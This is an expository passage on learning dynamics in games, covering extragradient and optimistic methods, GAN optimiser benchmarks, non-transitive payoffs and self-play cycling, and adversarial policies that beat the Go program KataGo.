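After two steps, both parameters have been multiplied by 1 − h². With h = 0.1, they shrink by 1% every two steps, about as much as with extragradient, which needs twice as many gradient computations. If both players used the same step size, whether positive or negative, every step would move them further from the equilibrium.

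Shugart, Wang and Altschuler are the first to prove that negative momentum converges in all smooth convex-concave games. They use β = −½ and a step size of 1/(5L), where L is the gradient's maximum rate of change. The bound doesn't require averaging parameters, but it applies to an iterate chosen at random from the run, so it doesn't guarantee that the last iterate is good. When each player's loss has at least some minimum curvature in that player's own parameters, the number of steps grows in proportion to κ, the ratio of L to that minimum curvature. Earlier work had argued that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as κ^1.5, but only for simultaneous updates.

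The table lists these results. The rate for the average applies to combined exploitability, and the other rates apply to the length of the field. The last row covers a method for noisy gradients, which is discussed later.

| Method | Games | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, fixed steps | convex-concave | average | 1/T |
| Extragradient, fixed steps | convex-concave | last iterate | 1/√T |
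| Extragradient with anchoring | convex-concave | last iterate | 1/T |
| Extragradient, power-law steps | bilinear | last iterate | nearly 1/T |
| Gradient play, some negative steps | several classes, including bilinear | last iterate | 1/T |
| Alternating play, negative momentum | convex-concave | random iterate | 1/√T |
| Perturbed extragradient, noisy gradients | convex-concave | last iterate | 1/T^(1/4) |

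All but the last row assume exact gradients, but training a network relies on estimates from small random batches of data. Zheng, Li and So point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026) that with noisy gradients the last iterate of extragradient or the optimistic method may fail to converge even in a bilinear game. In the xy game, if every gradient has a random error of variance σ², each extragradient update with step size h removes a fraction of about h² from the squared distance to the equilibrium and adds about h²σ². These effects balance when the squared distance is about σ², whatever the step size, so smaller steps don't bring the iterates closer. Smaller steps do help in ordinary minimisation, where the pull towards the minimum is proportional to h and the noise to h².

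Zheng and colleagues therefore add (τ/2)x² − (τ/2)y² to the objective. This gives each player's loss its own curvature, so the pull is again proportional to h. The R1 penalty does the same for the discriminator in the Dirac-GAN. A larger τ speeds up convergence but moves the equilibrium further from the original game's. As a result, the last iterate converges at a rate of only 1/T^(1/4), even when τ is chosen for the length of the run.

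### Slow convergence of optimistic multiplicative weights

In games with finitely many moves, the players adjust probabilities. Multiplicative weights is the finite-step version of the replicator dynamics, and in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium it moves away from that equilibrium. The optimistic version counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts the previous ones:

p_new(a) is proportional to p(a) × exp(η × [2 × latest payoff of a − previous payoff of a])

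Here p(a) is the probability of move a and η is the step size. Earlier work had proved that play converges to the equilibrium when it is unique, but that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For any number of rounds, there is a game with two moves per player in which the final strategies are still exploitable by a fixed amount.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, trace the slowness to equilibria in which some move is played very rarely. If δ is the smallest probability in a fully mixed equilibrium, the number of steps needed to come close to it grows exponentially in 1/δ, which they prove is unavoidable. In one example, both players start by mixing two moves equally, but the equilibrium puts 90% probability on one of them. After 1,500 steps, they have made much less progress toward equilibrium than in a game whose equilibrium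 mixes the moves equally.

This happens because, when the rule gives a move a probability close to zero, even a large change in the move's total payoff barely changes that probability. The optimistic correction depends on how much the opponent's strategy changed in the last round, so it almost vanishes when the players are near the edge of the range of strategies.

How slow the method looks depends on whether we measure distance from the equilibrium probabilities or exploitability. In some games, every strategy the players use within a given number of rounds is far from those probabilities. But if each player has two moves, at least one of the strategy pairs they use in T rounds has a combined exploitability of at most about 1/√T. A player who could identify that pair would have a nearly safe strategy, even though the player's last strategy may be poor.

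Orabona proves that the method does eventually converge in every smooth convex-concave game where each player chooses a probability distribution, even if the game has many equilibria. The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't rule out arbitrarily slow convergence. ChatGPT helped find the key step of the proof.

### Results on GANs

Daskalakis and colleagues first tried optimism on a small WGAN that learns the mean of a normal distribution. Gradient descent cycled around the true mean, while the optimistic method converged to it. Gradient penalties, ordinary momentum and extra discriminator steps narrowed the cycle but did not eliminate it.

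They then generated 40,000 six-letter DNA sequences from a known distribution, which let them measure error directly, and trained WGANs to reproduce that distribution, with 50 runs for each optimiser and learning rate. The optimistic method had a lower error than the other variants of gradient descent when they selected models by the discriminator's loss on held-out data. Optimistic Adam, which applies the optimistic correction to Adam's steps, performed best at the end of training.

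Optimistic Adam also reached a higher inception score than Adam on CIFAR-10. It worked best with one discriminator step per generator step, whereas Adam needed five. This fits the theory, because several discriminator steps in a row make the generator's next gradient harder to predict.

Gidel and colleagues ran a broader comparison on CIFAR-10. They combined Adam with extragradient into ExtraAdam, tuned every method separately, and trained each for 500,000 generator updates with five random seeds. The table gives each method's best inception score per run, averaged over the five seeds, where higher is better.

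| Optimiser | WGAN, DCGAN network | WGAN-GP, residual network | WGAN-GP, uniform parameter average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous | 6.05 | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Adam, five discriminator steps | 5.45 | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| ExtraAdam | 6.38 | 7.90 | 8.47 |
| ExtraAdam, reusing past gradients | 5.98 | 7.84 | 8.01 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | 7.98 | 8.18 |

ExtraAdam beats the better version of Adam by 0.33 on both networks, and by 0.46 with averaging. The methods that need less computation are less consistent. Optimistic Adam is 0.41 ahead of Adam on the residual network but 0.31 behind on DCGAN, where reusing past gradients doesn't help either. On the residual network, averaging adds about as much as extragradient does, and the two gains combine. ExtraAdam computes twice as many gradients per update as simultaneous Adam, which may explain part of its advantage over that baseline. It doesn't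 explain ExtraAdam's lead over Adam with five discriminator steps, which needs more computation than ExtraAdam.

*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* reports a similar benefit for stability.

In this 2018 paper, GANs trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA with plain Adam got noticeably worse after a while, but adding an extragradient step kept them stable.

The evidence that these gains lasted is weaker. A year later, Berard and colleagues compared Adam with ExtraAdam on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that they behaved very similarly, although ExtraAdam had slightly better inception scores and Adam sometimes ended at unstable points. Better networks and losses have since brought much larger improvements. ExtraAdam with averaging lowered the best earlier FID on CIFAR-10 from 21.7 by roughly 5%, while R3GAN, which uses neither extragradient nor optimism, reached 1.96. The evaluations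 may differ in detail, but not by enough to explain a tenfold gap.

R3GAN's developers didn't test extragradient, so this doesn't show that it has become useless. A gradient penalty already provides some of the attraction that extragradient would add, so the remaining benefit may be too small to justify a second gradient computation. Averaging adds almost no computation, and some prominent image GANs used it by 2018.

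### Outside the convex-concave case

Some guarantees extend a little beyond convex-concave games. Choudhury (2025), in *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization*, proves convergence results for extragradient under the weak Minty condition, which allows gradient play to point away from a solution, but only by a limited amount relative to the length of the field. A solution here is a stationary point and need not be an equilibrium. For example, the game with losses −0.05x² − xy and −0.05y² + xy meets this condition, but its solution is the origin, where each player's loss is at a maximum in that player's own variable.

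Three results from 2021 limit what any such method can achieve in general. A small zero-sum game illustrates the first two. One player lowers and the other raises

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − ½x² + xy + ½y² − ¼y⁴

The only stationary point is the origin. Under gradient play, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴), which is positive at distances below 1 and negative at distances above √2. From any starting point except the origin, play therefore enters the ring between these distances and circles there forever. Extragradient doesn't help, because the origin repels it at every step size. Consensus optimisation with small steps and γ above ½ does converge to the origin, but either player could improve by moving away from it in any direction.

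Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2021), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, prove that such cycles trap a wide class of methods, including extragradient and the optimistic method. Their theorem covers noisy gradients and step sizes that shrink to zero at suitable rates. If a game has an attracting cycle that contains no stationary point, these methods converge to the cycle with probability arbitrarily close to 1, provided they start nearby with small enough steps. The corrections fail because their inward pull shrinks to zero with the step size. The theorem doesn't cover fixed step sizes, and it doesn't show that GAN games contain such cycles.

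The theorem in Letcher's *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* covers any algorithm that avoids strict maxima and can settle only at stationary points. Letcher constructs a two-player game in which no such algorithm can converge, because the only stationary point is a strict maximum for both players. Both losses in this game rise to infinity whenever the parameters do, so the failure doesn't require a loss that can fall without limit, as a player's loss can in the small game above if both parameters grow in the right directions. With a single loss this can't happen, because a smooth loss that rises to infinity in every direction always has a minimum. The theorem still allows algorithms that converge in every game with an acceptable stationary point, and Letcher leaves open whether large games such as GANs behave like the constructed one.

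Even when a solution exists, finding it may take too long. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, 2021) study the problem of finding approximate local equilibria, points where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a short distance. They consider smooth functions on a bounded region defined by linear constraints, with the distance short enough that such a point always exists. Finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general finite game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

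They also prove a bound that doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. In the worst case, an algorithm that can only query the function's values and gradients needs a number of queries that grows exponentially in at least one of 1/ε, the number of parameters, and two measures of how fast the function and its gradient change. For the corresponding minimisation problem, gradient descent needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε. The hard cases use constraints that link the two players' parameters, which ordinary GAN training doesn't have. The bound also concerns the worst function in the class, so particular families of games may still be easy to solve.

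## Non-transitive strategies and how self-play comes to cycle

Extragradient, optimism and gradient penalties address training steps that circle an equilibrium. Self-play can also cycle when each new agent clearly beats the one before it. Whether this happens depends primarily on the payoffs between agents.

### What self-play assumes

Let F(v, w) be the average payoff to agent v when it plays agent w. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both players choose from the same strategies, F(v, w) = −F(w, v), and v beats w if F(v, w) is positive. If every game ends in a win or a loss, F can be v's win rate minus 0.5. Payoffs are transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. They are non-transitive if, for some three agents, A beats B and B beats C, but A loses to or ties with C.

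Plain self-play relies on transitivity because it trains each new agent only against the latest one. If payoffs are transitive and each agent beats the one before it, then each agent also beats all earlier ones. Training then can't return to an earlier strategy, because the new agent would have to beat a copy of itself.

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi and colleagues use "transitive" in a stricter sense, requiring a rating f for which the payoff F(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). An agent then improves against every opponent by raising f, so the choice of opponent makes no difference. In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) show that much the same holds if the payoff is any increasing function of the rating difference, since the gradients against different opponents then differ in size but not direction. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the directions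 differ too, because training against rock makes an agent more like paper and therefore worse against scissors.

Training only against the latest agent can work well. In the card game Big 2, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that training against the current policy did slightly better than training against saved earlier ones when the training budget was small, probably because old versions make mistakes the learner has already learned to exploit. In Chinese chess, however, *JiangJun* (2023) shows three successive agents from the self-play program AlphaZero that form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

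### Splitting a table of results into ratings and a cycle

Most games mix the two kinds of payoff, and a table of results can be split to show how much of each it contains. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the win rates of three Go programs. Two are versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network (which estimates who is winning) and one using a policy network (which proposes moves). The third is an older program, Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of their games, the policy version beat Zen in all of theirs, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of theirs.

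In this worked example, each payoff is a win rate minus 0.5. The last column gives the average of each row, including the zero for a program playing itself.

| | Value | Policy | Zen | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.033 |
| Policy | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Zen | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.133 |

Each program's rating is the average of its row. The transitive part of each payoff is the difference between the two programs' ratings, and the cyclic part is the rest.

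| Match | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value against Policy | 0.2 | −0.067 | 0.267 |
| Policy against Zen | 0.5 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| Zen against Value | 0.1 | −0.167 | 0.267 |

The cyclic part is the same in all three matches, so it is a game of rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.267. The ratings alone would predict the wrong winner in two of the three matches. Since the two parts are orthogonal, their sums of squares add up to that of the payoffs, and the cyclic part accounts for 71% of the total. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* applies the same split to the log-odds of winning, which ties it to the Elo ratings used in chess, but a win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds.

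More agents allow more cycles. *Decompositions of two player games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2011) proves that the cyclic part of any such table is a sum of rock-paper-scissors games, each between three of the agents. A table of n agents has n − 1 independent rating differences and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent cycles of this kind, which for ten agents are 9 and 36 respectively.

Payoffs can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. The ratings are 0.033 for A, 0.133 for B and −0.167 for C, and the cyclic part is 0.15. Self-play starting from C still reaches A, because B is the best response to C and A is the best response to B. It then stays at A, since no agent beats it. The ratings are misleading because they put B above A, even though A beats both other agents. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki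 and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo scores misrank agents in this way across a range of similar tables.

The split also depends on which agents are in the table. A rating is an average over opponents, so adding copies of Zen would raise the policy version's rating without making it stronger. When Balduzzi and colleagues extend the split to infinitely many agents, such as all settings of a network's parameters, they have to choose a probability distribution over those agents.

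### The disc game

The simplest purely cyclic game with infinitely many strategies is the disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues use as their main example. Each agent is a point in the plane within a fixed distance of the centre. For v = (x, y) and w = (x′, y′), the payoff to v is

F(v, w) = yx′ − xy′

The payoff to v against w equals the product of their distances from the centre times the sine of the angle by which v is ahead of w, counting anticlockwise. On a circle of radius 1, the payoff is just the sine. An agent beats everyone less than half a turn behind it and loses to everyone less than half a turn ahead. Every agent's average payoff over the circle is zero, so all agents have the same rating.

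Suppose each round of self-play moves the agent 10° anticlockwise along this circle. Each new agent beats its predecessor by sin 10° ≈ 0.17. The table shows its results against older agents.

| Rounds back | 1 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

After 36 rounds the agent is back where it started. Testing it only against its last nine versions would suggest steady progress, because it beats the older ones by wider margins, but it starts losing to versions from 19 rounds back. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) avoids this problem by testing a simulated badminton player against 30 versions saved at even intervals throughout training, and reports signs of possible non-transitivity.

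Exploitability stays the same throughout. If opponents can be at most a distance of 1 from the centre, the most any of them can win against an agent is that agent's distance from the centre, so every agent on the circle has exploitability 1. Only the agent at the centre can't be exploited, because it ties with everyone. Larger steps don't help, since a full best response wins by 1 but moves a quarter turn ahead, and self-play with best responses therefore cycles through the same four points.

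Three agents spaced 120° apart play rock-paper-scissors, with each match won or lost by 0.87. Because the payoff is linear in each agent's position, playing the three with equal probability has the same effect as playing the agent at the centre. An agent that trains against this mixture gets no gradient, since the pulls from the three opponents cancel.

Whether the game looks cyclic depends on which agents are compared. If training starts at 0° and stops at 170°, later agents beat all earlier ones, so the table of results is transitive. The first tie comes at 180° and the first loss at 190°. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, borderline cases aside, any set of agents in a disc game forms a cycle through all of them if they surround the centre, and is fully transitive if they don't. So transitive results early in a run don't guarantee that the rest will be transitive.

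Any other table of this kind with n agents can also be written as a sum of at most n/2 disc games, each giving every agent its own position. A table of three agents needs only one. The three Go programs surround the centre of their disc game, while A, B and C from the previous example all lie to one side of the centre in theirs. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (Strang, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) uses this decomposition to find a game's main trade-offs from results alone. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single round of betting, the method identifies the trade-off between bluffing and calling.

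Researchers have also used disc games to model human preferences. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two responses, and the usual model of those choices gives each response a single rating, which rules out cycles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead place each response in one or more disc games. A single disc game can't contain both a cycle and a response that beats every member of it, because the members of a cycle surround the centre, and at least one of them beats any given response. Using more disc games can represent some such cases, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that no fixed number can represent them all. They therefore add an explicit rating, which improved accuracy on a standard benchmark by about 1.2% for one small model.

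### One agent in both roles of the xy game

The two players of the xy game have different roles, so neither can play against a copy of itself. Giving each agent a strategy for both roles makes self-play possible. Game theorists call this role-based symmetrisation. *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) compares it to chess, where a good player has to know how to play both white and black.

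As a worked example, let agent v = (x, y) play x in the first role and y in the second, and let it play against w = (x′, y′) twice, once in each role.

1. In the first role, v plays x against y′. It wants the product to be low, so it gains −xy′.
2. In the second role, v plays y against x′. It wants the product to be high, so it gains yx′.
3. In total v gains yx′ − xy′, which is exactly the payoff of the disc game.

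Gradient self-play trains v by taking small steps to improve against a copy of v that stays fixed during each step. The gradient of the payoff with respect to v is (−y′, x′), which equals (−y, x) because the opponent is a copy. So x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, the same rates as in gradient play on xy. A single agent that keeps beating its past selves in the disc game therefore follows the same orbit as two players who each adjust one number in the xy game.

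The two also match with finite steps. A simultaneous gradient step of size 0.176 turns the agent by 10°, as in the example above, and moves it about 1.5% further from the centre. If training put the agent back on the circle after each step, it would produce the same 36 agents.

The argument extends from xy to any zero-sum game in which one player lowers f(x, y) and the other raises it. An agent with strategies (x, y) earns f(x′, y) − f(x, y′) against an agent with strategies (x′, y′), and gradient self-play follows the same path as gradient play on f. The argument also applies to the original zero-sum GAN if each agent is a generator paired with a discriminator, and each agent's discriminator judges the other agent's generator.

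Games with finitely many moves behave similarly. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that when the two players have different roles, the purely cyclic games are sums of Matching Pennies games instead of rock-paper-scissors games. An agent that plays both roles of Matching Pennies has four pure strategies, one for each combination of heads and tails. These can be arranged in a cycle where each strategy beats the one before it by 2 and ties with the one opposite, like four points a quarter turn apart in the disc game.

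The pairing also connects the split of payoffs into ratings and cycles with the split of the game Jacobian, J = S + A, that Letcher and colleagues use. Suppose f(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + xy, and each agent holds both an x and a y. The terms a(x) and b(y) then contribute the difference between the two agents' ratings, where the rating of (x, y) is b(y) − a(x), and the term xy contributes a disc game. In such games, the terms whose curvature can pull gradient play towards an equilibrium become the transitive part of the payoff, and the interaction term that makes gradient play rotate becomes the cyclic part.

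### Where gradient steps converge and best responses do not

The two kinds of cycle separate once the payoff has a transitive part. As a further worked example, let agents choose any point in the plane, and charge each agent a cost of c/2 times its squared distance from the centre, paid to the opponent so that the game stays zero-sum:

F(v, w) = yx′ − xy′ − (c/2)(x² + y²) + (c/2)(x′² + y′²)

For any positive c, the agent at the centre now beats every other agent. A good learning rule ought to find it.

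With c = 0.5, gradient self-play converges to the centre. The agent turns at the same speed as before, but its distance from the centre shrinks at a rate of 0.5 times the current distance. After one full turn, about 4% of the original distance remains.

Full best responses, by contrast, spiral outward when c = 0.5. The best reply to w is a quarter turn ahead of w and 1/c times as far from the centre, so each response is twice as far out as the one before. From a starting distance of 1, the agents move to distances of 2, 4 and 8, and the tenth response is 1,024 away. Each response beats its predecessor, the first by 1.25 and the second by 5. But the second loses by 3.75 to the agent two rounds before it, and exploitability quadruples every round. If c were 1, the agents would repeat the same four points forever, as in the game ½x² + xy − ½y². If c were 2, each response would halve the distance,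 and best responses would converge too.

In this game the two rules differ only in how far they move the agent. A gradient step of size h moves it a fraction hc of the way from its current position to its best response. With c = 0.5, moving less than 40% of the way brings the agent closer to the centre, and moving more than 40% takes it further away.

Self-play in practice usually lies in between, because the learner takes many gradient steps against a frozen copy before a newer copy replaces it. With c = 0.5 and steps of size 0.1, nine steps per copy take the agent 37% of the way to its best response, and ten take it just over 40%. Replacing the opponent every nine steps therefore makes training converge, while replacing it every ten makes training slowly diverge, even though the payoffs are identical. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) makes the related,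 more general point that differences between the players' learning algorithms can drastically change how they converge.

An agent can lose to an earlier version even if it hasn't forgotten how to play against it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes cycling in self-play as agents forgetting how to play well against their past selves. In the disc game without a cost, remembering would not be enough, because no agent can beat every opponent in a set that surrounds the centre. With the cost, one agent beats all the others, but self-play with best responses moves away from it because each round rewards only a win over the latest opponent.

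## How much non-transitivity real games contain

In the disc game no agent beats all the others, while in a game decided by ratings alone the highest-rated agent beats everyone else. Chess, Go and StarCraft lie between these extremes. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that the amount of non-transitivity in such games depends on the players' skill.

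### The spinning-top hypothesis

A game's strategies can be stacked by strength, with the width of the stack at each height showing how many strategies beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues expect the stack to look like a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone. It is wide in the middle, where players have many styles and each style has its counters. It narrows again towards the top, where skill matters more than style. They make this claim for games that people play for enjoyment, not for every zero-sum game.

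They also prove that long cycles exist. In many games, both players can make a number of moves while either could still win, and a strategy can use those moves to encode its identity. Once both players have decoded each other's identity, they look up who should win in a shared table and play accordingly. The table can hold any pattern of results, including one enormous cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows any pattern among 47 strategies, and Go allows a cycle of at least 2^1000. But no sensible player announces its identity and then loses on purpose, so the theorem doesn't establish how many of the possible cycles a learner will meet.

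To measure the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues use Nash clustering:

1. Let a sample of agents play each other, and find a Nash equilibrium of the resulting table. If there are several, take the one that spreads probability most evenly.
2. Put every agent that this equilibrium uses into the top cluster.
3. Remove those agents and repeat with the rest until none are left.

Suppose a champion beats everyone, three club players beat one another in a cycle, and a novice loses to all of them. The clusters then have sizes 1, 3 and 1, which form a small spinning top. But cluster size is an imperfect measure of cycling, because agents that always draw with each other also end up in one cluster.

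Czarnecki and colleagues applied this to nine games. Eight were small enough for simple search programs: tic-tac-toe and a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, and Go, Hex and Quoridor on boards of 3 × 3 or 4 × 4. For each of these, they built about 1,000 agents by varying how far the program searched and which random numbers it used, and added agents that searched for ways to lose. For the ninth, StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game. All nine games showed the expected shape.

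This evidence is weaker than nine successes out of nine suggests. The search agents move at random when they can't see the end of the game, so agents that search further have less room to differ. In tic-tac-toe, a search nine moves deep covers the whole game, so 50 agents with different random seeds play identically. Part of the narrowing at the top therefore comes from how the researchers made the agents. The StarCraft agents had been trained to beat earlier ones, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the result may reflect AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

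The shape did not appear in some games. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several fields and try to win as many fields as possible, the clusters kept growing with skill, and Kuhn poker looked similar. In both games a good player has to be unpredictable, so even the strongest play mixes many pure strategies.

### How many opponents an agent needs

The hypothesis predicts how many past opponents an agent has to face in training. Czarnecki and colleagues first consider an idealised game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a strategy that beats every current member.

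If the population contains an entire layer, the newcomer can't come from that layer, since no strategy beats itself. It can't come from a lower layer either, so it must come from a higher one. Training therefore keeps improving if the population is at least as large as the widest layer it has to pass through. An agent that starts above the widest layer, perhaps because it searches ahead or has learned from human games, needs fewer opponents.

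They tested a looser version of this on their tables of results. The population began with the weakest agents, and at each step the weakest agent that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations cycled in all the real games. Above a critical size, training reached the strongest agents in almost every case. In the disc game, no population size stopped the cycling, while in a game based purely on ratings, a population of one was enough. Nobody can calculate the critical size for a full-sized game in advance, because finding the widest layer would require examining the entire game.

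### Human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in games between people on two online servers, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. The databases hold more than a billion games, but the researchers sampled 120,000 a month from Lichess, so the table for a full year uses about 1.4 million.

Individual players face too few opponents to fill a table of results, so Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players by rating and treated each group as one strategy. They measured the size of the Nash clusters and counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles through each group. In every year from 2013 to 2020, both measures peaked between about 1300 and 1700 on the servers' rating scales. *JiangJun* reports a similar pattern for Chinese chess, using the same two measures on a sample of human games.

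Most players' ratings also lie between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the many counter-strategies at this level may keep players from improving. But missing games and chance could also produce a peak in cycles at this level, even if ratings alone determined the odds. Where two groups had never met, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that the ratings predict, which can't create a cycle. This must happen most often at the extremes, where there are few players. Where groups did meet, luck can create cycles. If two groups differ by ten rating points, the stronger should win about 51.4% of decisive games, and after 100 such games the weaker group will be ahead about a third of the time. Three equally strong groups will form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance alone.

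Averaging over all players with similar ratings also hides differences in style, which are the subject of the hypothesis. The study is therefore weak evidence for cycles between styles, and could overstate or understate them.

Sanjaya and colleagues also simulated training on their tables, using the same kind of fixed-size population as Czarnecki and colleagues. Training converged with populations of 50 or more, and the largest clusters had about 50 members. This agrees with the predicted link between cluster size and population size, but any false cycles in the tables would also affect the simulation.

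### Checkpoints of plain self-play

A more direct way to find cycling is to save versions of an agent (checkpoints) during training and have them play each other. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, did this for ten-round rock-paper-scissors in which agents remember the last three rounds. They saved 100 checkpoints per training scheme and played 30 matches between each pair.

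| Opponents during training | Results between checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Latest copy only | Agents beat the version just before them, but alternate between beating and losing to older ones |
| All past versions, recent ones favoured | Similar cycling |
| More recent half of past versions | Agents mostly beat that half, but lose to versions just outside it |
| All past versions, chosen uniformly | Agents beat most earlier versions |
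| Policy-space response oracles, a population method | Mostly progress, but agents after the 37th checkpoint lose to those from the 20th to the 26th |

Plain self-play cycled, as theory predicts, and training against the full history of past versions largely prevented cycling. Cycling still occurred when old versions were available but training favoured recent ones.

Hernandez and colleagues also compared whole sets of checkpoints, letting each set use its best mixture against the other. Although plain self-play's last iterate was a poor choice, its full set did as well as the others or better, probably because cycling had quickly taken it through rock, paper and scissors, which a player can combine into a safe mixture.

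They chose this game because it is highly cyclic, so their results are weak evidence of how often self-play cycles in other games. They also show only one run per scheme, although they describe it as typical of many. With 30 matches per pair, a measured win rate can easily be off by ten percentage points, but chance is unlikely to produce the broad pattern.

### Superhuman play without a league

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the main counterexample to the idea that plain self-play gets stuck. It reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without a league of specially trained opponents. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns in much the same way. An early version beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo's public training run was still active in April 2026, when it adopted a new large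 network.

These systems succeed partly because chess and Go hide nothing from the players, so in principle each game has an optimal strategy that needs no randomness, unlike rock-paper-scissors. AlphaZero also searches ahead before each move and trains its network to imitate the result of the search. An improvement found this way often helps against many opponents, not only the current one. Training also draws on a store of recent games, so it doesn't depend solely on the latest version of the network.

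Czarnecki and colleagues would add that search lets such programs start above the widest part of the spinning top. Cycles can still occur, and AlphaZero-style training did produce a rock-paper-scissors trio in Chinese chess, but the programs' results show that cycles need not prevent a very large gain in strength.

### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found that KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, can lose to a player that is not very strong. This should not happen if non-transitivity fades as players get stronger. The team trained an adversary against frozen versions of KataGo, rewarding it only for beating them, and used about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo.

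The table shows how often the adversary won, depending on how much KataGo searched. A visit is one step of the search, in which the program usually evaluates one more position.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits per move, the Go program KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. An adversary program beats it at this setting but loses to amateurs. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a cycle. If the payoff is the win rate minus 0.5, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5.

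Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that Go becomes mostly transitive among strong players. In the idealised game with layers, all members of a cycle must belong to the same layer, so a superhuman program would share a layer with amateurs and with an adversary that amateurs can beat. The spinning top could still narrow close to perfect play, because KataGo is superhuman but far from perfect. In that case, the narrow part begins far above the level that self-play has reached, so the hypothesis is less reassuring about existing programs.

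### Attempts at defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first was KataGo's own, after much more training of this kind. For the second, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training each side against the other's latest version. For the third, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design caused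 the weakness.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Another adversary found a new kind of weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo and won 91% of games at 512 visits. The defences still made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program used 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the program to defend against them.

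### Cycles, forgetting and unexplored weaknesses

An agent can lose to an opponent that seems weaker for several reasons, and we can't tell which from the result alone. Sometimes the loss comes from cyclic payoffs in the game itself, as in the disc game. The agent may also have forgotten how to beat an old opponent, or training may never have produced an opponent that exposed the weakness.

In Hernandez and colleagues' game, forgetting seems to explain many of the losses of plain self-play agents to their earlier versions. Agents that trained against the full history beat most earlier versions, so the game's payoffs didn't make that many losses unavoidable.

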